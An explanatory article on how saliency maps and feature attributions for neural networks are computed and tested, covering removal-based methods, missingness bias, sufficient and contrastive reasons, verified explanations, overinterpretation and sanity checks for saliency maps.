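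The paper compares these maps with older ones on 565 ImageNet photographs, using the vision transformer ViT-B/16. One measure is the share of the map that lies on the object. Another, pixel flipping, removes the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks the class score over the first fifth of the removals. A lower result means the map found pixels the network depended on.

| Method | Share on object (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
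|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 1.12 |
| LRP with the γ rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.10 |
| New game-based rule | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.17 |

Relevance rules beat both gradient maps on both measures, except that the rule best at marking the object does worse than SmoothGrad at pixel flipping. They also run more than ten times as fast as SmoothGrad. Every method in the table was tuned for marking objects. Tuning the new rule for pixel flipping and similar tests instead improved its score to 6.78, still behind AttnLRP. Concentrating the players' routes pulls the map onto the object, which can remove surroundings that the network used. A doctor or engineer choosing between these maps by eye would probably pick the sharper one.

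## Maps computed by removing parts of the input

Removal-based methods compute a saliency map by removing parts of the input and recording how the network's output changes. Unlike gradient and relevance methods, they don't need access to the network's internals, only the ability to send it inputs and read its outputs. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing two cases that differ in one circumstance. The paper shows that 26 published methods follow the same procedure and differ only in how they remove a part, which output they record, and how they combine the recorded outputs.

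### One procedure with different weights

The researcher divides the input into *d* parts, such as patches of an image, and chooses a subset *S* of parts to keep. Software replaces the other parts with a baseline and runs the network, which gives an output *f*(*x<sub>S</sub>*). After repeating this for many subsets, the software computes the score of part *i* as a weighted sum of the outputs:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} A_{iS}\, f(x_S)$$

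*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) shows that occlusion, RISE, LIME and Shapley values all have this form, each with its own weights *A*. The formula uses only the network's outputs, so all these methods have implementation invariance, which DeepLIFT lacks.

In a hypothetical image with two parts, the network gives a class a probability of 0.1 when both parts are hidden, 0.6 when only part 1 is visible, 0.4 when only part 2 is visible, and 0.9 when both are visible.

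Occlusion hides one part of the input at a time and scores each part by how much the network's output drops. Hiding part 1 lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.4, so part 1 scores 0.5. Hiding part 2 lowers it to 0.6, so part 2 scores 0.3. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) describes the original version from 2013, which slides a rectangle across the image. The method needs only *d* + 1 runs of the network for an input with *d* parts, but it fails when parts duplicate each other. If either part alone were enough for an output of 0.9, hiding one would change nothing, and both would score 0.

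The Shapley value avoids this by averaging how much each part adds to the output over all the orders in which the parts could appear. Part 1 raises the output from 0.1 to 0.6 if it comes first and from 0.4 to 0.9 if it comes second, so it adds 0.5 either way. Part 2 raises the output from 0.1 to 0.4 if it comes first and from 0.6 to 0.9 if it comes second, so it adds 0.3 either way. The Shapley values are therefore 0.5 and 0.3, which sum to 0.8, the whole difference between showing both parts and showing neither. Occlusion gives the same scores here because each part adds the same amount whether or not the other is visible. When either part is enough alone, whichever comes first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.4.

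For *d* parts, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(x_S)\bigr]$$

where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before part *i*. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the main argument for using it. Once someone has fixed how to remove parts, Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must sum to the change in output, absent parts must score zero, and a part's score must not fall if the network changes so that the part adds at least as much to every subset as before.

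RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) scores each part by the average output over the subsets in which it is visible. In the example, part 1 scores (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75 and part 2 scores (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65. RISE does not subtract the average output when the part is hidden, so its scores do not sum to the change in output. If the image had a third part that the network ignored, that part would score 0.5, the average of all four outputs, so only the differences between RISE scores are informative.

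For part 1, the three methods weight the four outputs as follows:

| Method | Neither visible | Part 1 only | Part 2 only | Both visible | Score of part 1 | Score if either part is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| RISE | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

### Sampling and superpixels

Each additional part of the input doubles the number of subsets. Lin and colleagues could compute exact scores for a wine-quality model with 11 inputs, which have 2,048 subsets. A photograph cut into 14 by 14 patches has about 10<sup>59</sup>, so for photographs they estimated Shapley values from 20,000 random subsets, or 50,000 in an experiment that needed more stable estimates. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that ResNet-50, a common convolutional network,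 processed 128 images in 0.039 seconds. At that speed, 20,000 runs take about six seconds, while a gradient map takes a single backward pass.

RISE samples masks that cover the image in large soft-edged blocks. The software draws a small grid, keeps each cell with a fixed probability, enlarges the grid to the size of the image with smooth transitions, and shifts it by a random distance. With *N* masks *M<sub>k</sub>*, the score of the pixel at location *λ* is

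$$\phi(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_k)\, M_k(\lambda)$$

where ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel. Each mask thus counts in proportion to the class's probability on the masked image. A 7-by-7 grid has 2<sup>49</sup> possible masks, whereas masking every pixel of a 224-by-224 image independently would give 2<sup>50,176</sup>. Petsiuk and colleagues add that scattered single-pixel changes can swing the output sharply, much as deliberate attacks on a network do.

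In one example, ResNet-50 predicted a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" marked the one black sheep. The grid used to make the masks limits the map's detail. Sakowicz found that grids with fewer than 6 cells per side gave stable but coarse maps, while grids with more than 12 gave noisy ones unless the software used over 10,000 masks. With small cells, a single mask is also less likely to hide or show a whole object.

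LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, reduces the number of parts by grouping similar neighbouring pixels into regions called superpixels. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) divides the method into three steps: segment the image, perturb it, and fit a simple model to the results. The simple model is linear. It predicts the output by adding up one coefficient for each visible superpixel, and the software chooses the coefficients that minimise

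$$\sum_{S} w(S)\Bigl(\beta_0 + \sum_{i\in S}\beta_i - f(x_S)\Bigr)^2$$

The coefficient *β<sub>i</sub>* is the score of superpixel *i*. The weight *w*(*S*) is larger for images closer to the original, so errors on those images count more in the fit. According to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), the default settings are 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples from the roughly 10<sup>15</sup> possible subsets.

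Every pixel in a superpixel gets the same score, so the map can be no better than the segmentation. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) names Quick-Shift as the default segmentation algorithm. Quick-Shift groups pixels by local similarity and has no information about objects. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that superpixel segmentation fails on noisy images and partly covered objects, and lets users draw the regions by hand instead. But a map built from regions that a doctor drew will look plausible to that doctor whatever the network computes.

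LIME's weights are a matter of judgement, and Lundberg and Lee showed that the usual choices do not produce Shapley values. They also found the weights that do:

$$w(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

LIME's regression with these weights is Kernel SHAP, the usual way to approximate Shapley values. With four parts, a subset of one or three parts has a weight of 0.25 and a subset of two has 0.125. Kernel SHAP therefore gives more weight to nearly empty and nearly full images, while LIME favours only nearly full ones. The empty and full subsets have infinite weight, which forces the scores to sum to the change in output. In the two-part example, this fixes *β*₀ at 0.1 and the sum of the scores at 0.8, and the best-fitting scores are again 0.5 and 0.3. Because the regression estimates all the scores together, it needs fewer runs of the network than estimating each one separately.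 It still uses only a sample of the subsets, so repeating the method on the same image can give a slightly different map.

### What to put in place of a missing part

Besides using a fixed baseline, Lin and colleagues describe two ways to replace removed parts of the input, both of which average the output over many replacements. The marginal method draws the missing values from other examples in the data regardless of what the visible parts contain, while the conditional method draws only values that fit the visible parts. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only when the parts are statistically independent.

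Suppose two thermometers always show the same reading and a network uses only the first. Both read 1, the average reading is 0, and the network's output equals the first reading. With marginal filling, hiding the first thermometer lowers the average output to 0 and hiding the second changes nothing, so their Shapley values are 1 and 0. Conditional filling sets a hidden reading to match the visible one, so the output stays at 1 as long as either thermometer is visible. Each then gets a Shapley value of 0.5, even though the network never uses the second.

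Maps made with conditional filling can therefore be unfaithful. Covert and colleagues nevertheless argue for this method because it is the only choice consistent with the standard axioms of probability. It is also harder to manipulate, because two networks that agree on all realistic inputs get the same scores, as Lin and colleagues prove. With a fixed baseline or marginal filling, the scores can differ greatly, and earlier researchers used this to build models whose reliance on sensitive attributes LIME and SHAP did not detect. In practice, the choice for images usually depends on computation, because realistic fillings take a lot of it to generate. They are also prone to error, and Lin and colleagues used only fixed baselines in their own image experiments.

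### Missingness bias

A photograph with black squares in it is an out-of-distribution input for most image classifiers, so the network's output may depend on the squares as well as on what remains visible. When Jain and colleagues masked parts of a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which parts were masked. They call this distortion missingness bias. It is a serious problem for every method in this family, because the drop in output when a patch is blacked out combines the loss of the patch's content with the effect of the black square, in unknown proportions.

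Jain and colleagues measured the bias on 10,000 ImageNet photographs by removing patches of 16 by 16 pixels. With half of each image black, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions often changed even when the least salient patches were removed first, and by the time a quarter of the image was black, they were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones.

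The vision transformer ViT-S did much better. Unlike a convolutional network, which needs a complete grid of pixels, a transformer can work with any subset of an image's tokens. Jain and colleagues therefore deleted the tokens of the removed patches after the network had added position information to each token. ViT-S mostly kept its predictions, and when they changed, the new ones were usually related to the old. Part of this advantage comes from the architecture, because ViT-S still showed less bias than ResNet-50 when the patches were blacked out instead, though more than it did with deletion.

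The bias also affected the maps. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight filler colours and compared the highest-scoring regions for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the regions agreed little more than random selections would. For ViT-S with deleted tokens, they agreed perfectly, but only because deletion involves no colour. In a more informative test, the researchers removed the highest-scoring regions and counted how many answers changed. ViT-S's answers changed fastest when regions were removed according to its own LIME map, whereas ResNet-50's own map did no better than another network's map or a random ranking. The ResNet-50 maps may still have had some value, because this test also blacks out patches and the bias could have hidden a real difference between the maps.

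*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) claims that discarding tokens avoids missingness bias altogether. A transformer that receives black patches is still exposed to this bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to detect brain tumours. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of one scan, the model's prediction changed from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by how much the frequency of each predicted class shifts when parts of the input are missing. Some of this shift is legitimate, since a scan with its tumour blacked out should look healthier. But the shift persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

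### Remedies and what they cost

Changing the filler colour does not help much. Jain and colleagues found similar bias with the dataset's average colour and with random colours. Blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise objects in fully blurred photographs, so blurring leaves some evidence in place and can make a region look less important than it is.

Inpainting uses a second network to fill the removed region with realistic content. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* introduces LIME-G, which applies this to LIME. The filled images look more natural, but the map depends on both networks. If the second network redraws an octopus's arm from the visible surroundings, the arm will seem unimportant. Sridhar and colleagues add that such methods are complex and can introduce artifacts.

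Another remedy is to train the classifier on masked images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches missing at random. Its predictions then stayed the same until far more patches had been removed, and the LIME map computed for the retrained network did better than the random ranking. Training took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. A larger drawback is that the map now describes the retrained network, which may rely on different features from the original. For ViT-S with deleted tokens, retraining made little difference, so researchers can study the original network directly.

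Sridhar and colleagues propose a much cheaper correction, called MCal, that leaves the network's weights alone. It takes the logits *z* for a masked input and transforms them:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

The software fits *W* and *b* so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the network's prediction for the intact one. Decker and colleagues adjust the temperature to fix a related problem, poorly calibrated confidence on masked inputs. MCal can correct a skew towards "healthy", but temperature scaling cannot, because it never changes which class the network picks. In tests on medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did. On the brain scans, it also helped LIME and SHAP find regions that could sustain the original prediction on their own.

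MCal fits six numbers for two classes but about a million for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which makes overfitting likely unless researchers restrict *W*. MCal also needs logits for pairs of intact and masked inputs, which some commercial language models do not provide. The map explains the network together with its correction, so it may not match the network that a hospital runs.

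## The conditions under which a prediction holds

A saliency map ranks the parts of an input, but it does not show how many of the top-ranked parts the network needs, or whether changing one of them would change the prediction. People sometimes call these limits the "boundary conditions" for an inference, but the phrase has no settled technical meaning here. Researchers instead ask which part of the input is enough to keep the prediction, what change would flip it, and for which inputs each answer holds.

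Suppose a network outputs 1 for "zebra" if at least two of an image's three patches contain stripes, and 0 otherwise. In one image, all three patches are striped. The patches play identical roles, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/3. Any two of them are enough for "zebra", but nobody could read this off the map, because networks with other rules produce the same one:

| Striped patches the network needs | Shapley value of each patch | Enough to keep "zebra" | Enough to flip it, if changed |
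|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 1/3 | Any one patch | All three patches |
| At least two | 1/3 | Any two patches | Any two patches |
| All three | 1/3 | All three patches | Any one patch |

Occlusion does no better, since it gives every patch a score of 0 under either of the first two rules. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, found the same problem with film reviews. When a review contained four different expressions of praise, deleting any one word made little difference, and their method sometimes marked no word as important.

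Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give exact definitions for the last two columns. Let *f*(*x*) be the class that the network assigns to the input *x*, let *S* be a set of its parts, and let *z* be any other input. The set *S* is a sufficient reason if

$$f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z$$

where the parts in *S* keep their values from *x* and all other parts take theirs from *z*. It is a contrastive reason if changing only the parts in *S* can alter the class:

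$$f(z_S;\, x_{\bar S}) \neq f(x) \quad \text{for some } z$$

A set is therefore sufficient exactly when no change outside it can flip the prediction, so every contrastive set shares at least one part with every sufficient set. In the second row of the table, for example, any two pairs of patches have a patch in common.

A highlighted region does not by itself show whether the prediction depends on that region or whether the region suffices for the prediction. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that a reader can interpret a selected set of features either way. If an image has three striped patches and the network needs only one to predict "zebra", the first patch suffices, but the prediction does not depend on it because either of the others would do.

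### Sufficient input subsets and anchors

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller et al., 2018) describes a search for sufficient input subsets, which are small sets of input features that keep the network's output at or above a chosen threshold *τ* when average values replace all the other features. The search, called backward selection, masks features one at a time, each time choosing the one whose loss lowers the output least, until none are left. It then restores them in reverse order until the output reaches *τ*. The restored features form the first subset. The algorithm masks that subset and repeats the search on the rest, stopping when the remaining features can no longer bring the output to *τ*.

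With the three striped patches, the algorithm masks one patch without losing the "zebra" prediction, then masks the other two, and restores the last two it masked as the first subset. The remaining patch is not enough for "zebra", so the search ends with one pair, although two other pairs would have worked equally well. Carter and colleagues accept this because subsets that share no features keep the computation manageable and the list short enough to read. In one beer review, they found three separate groups of words, each enough for the network to predict a positive aroma rating.

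The algorithm guarantees that removing any single feature from a subset lowers the output below *τ*, but a smaller subset may exist. Checking every subset would take far too long. Even with backward selection, the number of runs grows with the square of the number of features, so finding the first subset in an image of 32 by 32 pixels takes about 525,000 runs.

"Enough" here means enough when average values fill the gaps. Anchors, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, draws many different fillings at random and requires the prediction to survive nearly all of them. Bassan, Huang and Katz write this kind of condition as

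$$P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr) \ge \delta$$

where *δ* is the required share, such as 0.95. Suppose each hidden patch is striped half the time, independently of the others. If the image keeps one striped patch, at least one of the other two is striped in 75% of fillings, so one patch does not meet a *δ* of 0.95. If hidden patches are striped 80% of the time, the figure rises to 96% and one patch is enough. The network is the same in both cases, and only the source of the fillings has changed.

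Probabilities also make the search harder, because fixing more of the image can lower the probability of the prediction. For example, suppose a network answers "zebra" when at least two of an image's three patches are striped, and the image has two striped patches and one plain one. If each hidden patch has a 50% chance of being striped, the network answers "zebra" 50% of the time with nothing fixed. Fixing only the plain patch reduces this to 25%, since both of the others must then be striped. A search algorithm therefore cannot rely on a larger set being at least as good as a smaller one. Under this definition, finding a set from which nothing can be dropped is NP-hard even for decision trees, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

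### Sets that come with a proof

Random sampling can miss a filling that flips a prediction. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) checked subsets from Anchors and from backward selection against every possible filling within a small distance of the original image. On three image collections, at most 25% of the subsets passed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, 3% of the Anchors subsets passed and none of the backward-selection subsets did. The test is stricter than anything either method promises, but it shows that a subset can be sufficient for the sampled fillings without being sufficient for all of them.

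A formal explanation is a set of features with a proof that they are sufficient to guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The proof comes from a verifier, a program that calculates bounds on a network's outputs. In an example from Bassan and colleagues, a toy network receives the input (0, 1, 1) and outputs 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. To check whether the second and third features are sufficient, the verifier fixes both at 1 and lets the first take any value from 0 to 1. A hidden neuron with weights 2, 2 and 1 must then output between 3 and 5. The verifier calculates such ranges through to the final layer and gets 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. These ranges do not overlap, so the network predicts class 2 for every value of the first feature.

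The standard algorithm starts with all features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. If the verifier proves that the class still cannot change, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes it again as part of the explanation. This takes one query per feature, and each query takes exponential time in the worst case. For small networks, Bassan and colleagues measured an average of 208 seconds per image for handwritten digits and 6.5 hours for traffic signs. They cut these times to 122 seconds and 2.8 hours by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network. The smaller network's output ranges enclose those of the original, so anything the verifier proves for it also holds for the original. If a proof fails, the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

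The result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) gives an example with three features in which the second and third are sufficient together but neither is sufficient alone. The algorithm may return this pair because neither feature can be removed from it, even though the first feature is sufficient by itself. A good order would free the unimportant features first, but this requires knowing which features matter, which the explanation is meant to show.

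FAME avoids choosing an order by freeing many features at once. It adds up the most that each feature could take from the winning class's lead, and frees a set of features only if the total is smaller than the lead. If the lead is 10 and three features could reduce it by at most 3, 4 and 5, FAME can free the first two, which total 7, but not all three, which total 12. Testing each feature separately would not be enough, because under the two-of-three rule the prediction survives a change to any one patch but flips when two change. Boumazouza and colleagues used FAME to produce the first explanations of this kind for a residual network, a common deep design, on CIFAR-10. Its bounds are conservative, so it may keep pixels that the prediction does not need.

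For larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) tests a network with 230,000 activations on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The standard algorithm took about four hours per image and returned an average of 452 pixels, all included only because the verifier timed out. The paper's own method separates the pixels it proves harmless, those for which it finds a change that flips the class, and those it cannot settle. It lets the unsettled pixels vary in later queries, which makes flips easier to find. This method took an average of 74 minutes and returned 457 pixels, including 207 for which it found a flip. These averages cover only three images. An explanation that includes more than half of an image's pixels is also hard to use, even if the proof is sound, though the paper shows one image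 in which the pixels with flips trace a recognisable change to the digit.

Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still, since it can take exponentially many verifier queries. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, examine whether simpler networks avoid this problem. In a neural additive model, each feature has its own small network and the outputs are added together, so no feature affects what another contributes. The number of queries then grows only in proportion to the number of features. Refaeli and colleagues prove that once features can interact, the problem is as hard as for networks in general, even if each interaction involves only a small, fixed number of features.

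They propose two solutions. One is to use models with few overlapping interactions, and the other is to use a stricter test of sufficiency, in which a shared feature can take a different value in each component of the model. In their example, one component outputs −2 when the shared feature is 0 and 3 when it is 1, while the other does the reverse. The total is always 1, so the predicted class does not change. The stricter test adds the lowest output of each component, gets −4, and rejects a set of features that is in fact sufficient. Any set that passes is sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary. In experiments on nine benchmarks, the sets were still much smaller than those from the one-at-a-time algorithm.

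### Changes that would flip the prediction

A counterfactual explanation is an input close to the original that the network assigns to a different class. If closeness is measured by the number of features changed, the features changed in the closest counterfactual are the smallest contrastive reason. A search guided by gradients often finds a counterfactual quickly, since one example is enough to show that the class can change. Proving that no smaller change would work is NP-hard for neural networks.

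Counterfactuals and attribution scores can point to different features. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley value. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 to a risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally:

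| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter with two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. If the applicant is 3.5 points over the limit, correcting either of these alone would not change the decision, but correcting the credit history or the use of credit would get the loan approved. If the record of credit use is wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the letter. Testing one correction at a time is not a reliable way to find which factors matter either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither seems to matter.

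Attribution methods can also use the nearest point on the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, as their baseline. Scores measured from this point divide up only the margin by which the input is on its side of the boundary, whereas scores measured from a black image divide up the whole output. The Wells Fargo researchers list this point among their possible baselines, though their own illustration uses a strong applicant. Shanklin and colleagues favour a baseline near the boundary for rejection letters, because the bank has to explain to applicants where they fell short of the standard for approval.

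In a linear model, this baseline gives the same scores to all inputs that are equally far past the boundary. Suppose the risk score is 2*a* + *b* and an applicant is 5 points over the limit. The shortest way to the boundary lowers *a* by 2 and *b* by 1, so *a* scores 2 × 2 = 4 and *b* scores 1. Another applicant who is 5 points over gets the same scores, even if their *a* is excellent and their *b* is terrible. Recording *a* in different units would also change the split, because it changes which point is nearest. For an image classifier, the nearest point on the boundary may be a copy of the photograph with changes too faint to see, and the map then shows where those changes are.

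### The range of inputs

Claims about sufficiency and flips depend on which alternative inputs are allowed. Suppose a patch counts as striped when its contrast is at least 0.5, and the three patches each have a contrast of 0.9. If contrasts may change by at most 0.3, every patch stays striped, so the empty set is sufficient and no counterfactual exists. If they may change by 0.5, any patch can drop to 0.4, and two patches have to stay fixed to guarantee the prediction. A proof for small changes therefore doesn't guarantee the prediction for a photograph taken in different light. Extending the proof to every possible image would include many that no camera will produce, which can make the sufficient set too large to be informative.

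Bassan, Huang and Katz define a global version of the probabilistic condition, which averages over all the inputs in a dataset instead of explaining one. They prove that for a fixed dataset, an algorithm can find in a reasonable time a global set of features from which none can be dropped, even for neural networks. The same task for a single input remains NP-hard. A global set suits tables, where each column has the same meaning in every row, such as income. For photographs it would be a fixed list of pixel positions, which has little meaning when the object can be anywhere in the frame.

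### Overinterpretation

Sufficient subsets have revealed a problem in image classifiers that can't be seen from accuracy scores. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, use "overinterpretation" for cases where a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person. They ran backward selection on three kinds of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. When a network classified an image with at least 99% confidence, fewer than 5% of the image's pixels were enough, on average, to keep the confidence at that level.

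They then kept the last 5% of pixels in the masking order, about 51 per image, and set the rest to zero. The networks classified these images almost as accurately as whole ones, and with slightly more confidence. Four people classified 19% of such images correctly, compared with about 94% of whole images. They got 40% right when shown 30% of the pixels, and 68% when shown half of the pixels.

Carter and colleagues used ImageNet photographs of 89,401 pixels, and backward selection would have needed about four billion runs of the model per photograph. They instead ranked pixels by gradient and masked 100 at a time. On average, Inception v3, a convolutional network, kept 90% confidence with 9% of a photograph's pixels. Many of these pixels were near the borders, outside the object. In a photograph of a pizza they followed the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light they were in the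 sky.

Networks trained only on the selected pixels did almost as well as networks trained on whole images, when tested on pixels selected in the same way:

| Training images | Test images | CIFAR-10 accuracy (ResNet18, 5% of pixels) | ImageNet accuracy (Inception v3, 10% of pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Whole | Selected pixels | 94.8% | 73.9% |
| Whole | Random pixels | 10.1% | 0.8% |
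| Selected pixels | Selected pixels | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| Random pixels | Random pixels | 51.3% | 64.5% |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels, including those at the borders of ImageNet photographs, carry real statistical signals that hold for new images from the same benchmark. The fourth row is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The algorithm chose which pixels to keep after the first network had processed each whole image, including the test images, so the choice may reveal that network's answer. The last row avoids this problem because the pixels were chosen at random. A network trained on a random tenth of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph was right 64.5% of the time among 1,000 classes, so scattered pixels carry a great deal of information.

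The search method may also partly explain the concentration at the borders. On CIFAR-10, the gradient shortcut selected more pixels near the edges than full backward selection did. One network's selected pixels gathered along the bottom edge only because of how the software broke ties, and they moved towards the centre when it broke ties at random. All of these subsets were still sufficient when run through the network.

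One of two measures that reduced overinterpretation, as judged by larger sufficient subsets, was to average the logits of several networks. Averaging five ResNet18 networks also raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.1%. Carter and colleagues suggest that each network relies on its own patterns, so a subset has to include the patterns of several networks. In support of this, when two ResNet18 networks were trained from different random starts, one reached only 26% accuracy on the 5% of pixels chosen for the other. But if so, a larger subset may just combine several meaningless patterns.

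The second measure, input dropout, deletes a random fifth of the pixels in both training and testing. It also enlarged the subsets. ResNet18's accuracy fell by one percentage point on ordinary images but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted ones. This gain is better evidence than subset size that the network had learned to rely on more robust features. Carter and colleagues consider both measures partial solutions and better training data the real remedy.

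Language models have the same weakness. In 2018, Feng and colleagues studied it through input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the least important word from a text while the prediction stays the same. Wallace and colleagues cite this work as showing that models can be highly confident about the meaningless snippets that remain. As with images, such confidence can have a statistical basis. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task is to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "nobody" and "sleeping", and models that see only the second sentence do far better than guessing. Wallace and colleagues found that "nobody" was the most important word every time it appeared in a contradiction.

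### Calibrated confidence in meaningless evidence

A network can rely on these patterns and still be well calibrated on the benchmark, because they predict the right class there and calibration does not depend on which features the network uses. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which dermatologists tended to place beside growths they already suspected. Suppose 90% of the growths photographed with a ruler are cancerous, and the network answers "cancer" with 90% confidence whenever a photograph contains a ruler. It is perfectly calibrated on these photographs. In a clinic that puts a ruler in every picture, where 10% of growths are cancerous, it would still answer "cancer" with 90% confidence but be right only 10% of the time.

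To test whether miscalibration could explain their results, Carter and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to one network of each kind. In ResNet18, the ECE fell from 2.5% to 1.0% and the average sufficient subset at 99% confidence grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image, but the pixels still meant nothing to a person. VGG16's subsets grew the most, from 2.2% to 8.3% of the image, but only 23 of the 10,000 test images still reached 99% confidence after scaling.

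## Testing whether a map is faithful to the network

Nobody has a correct saliency map for a network that classifies photographs, so researchers test maps indirectly. They scramble the network and see whether the map changes, remove the highlighted pixels and see whether the answer changes, or retrain the network without those pixels. They also build small networks whose workings they know in advance.

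### Randomising weights or labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without using a neural network. They designed two tests to catch maps that depend mainly on the image.

The first test replaces learned weights with random numbers. In the cascading version, the researchers randomise the last layer, compute the map again, randomise the layer below, and continue until no learned weights remain. If the map still looks the same at that point, it cannot reflect anything the network learned. The second test shuffles the training labels, so that a photograph of a bird may be labelled "truck", and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of these random labels right. This network has memorised its training images and can only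 guess on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Results were mixed for integrated gradients and gradient times input. In maps of a bird photograph, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score changed little. When the researchers kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, so the edges in the image show through even when the gradients are random. Someone looking only at the coloured overlay could mistake the randomised network's map for the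 trained network's.

Later work showed that a faithful method can fail this test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A trained network and a random one may both respond to it, so the correct maps for the two networks could be nearly the same. They created tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from a fixed group of classes that included espresso. In the example maps, guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network but both halves for an untrained one. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the test on these tasks, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

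A useless method can also pass. Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity partly with SSIM, an index that compares two maps patch by patch. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examine one of its factors:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here *σ<sub>A</sub>*² and *σ<sub>B</sub>*² are the variances of the scores in the two patches, *σ<sub>AB</sub>* is their covariance, and *C* is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.05 and *C* is 0.001. Two maps with a covariance of 0.03 get 0.60. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero and get 0.01, which is an almost perfect pass. The speckle in gradient maps therefore helps them pass this test.

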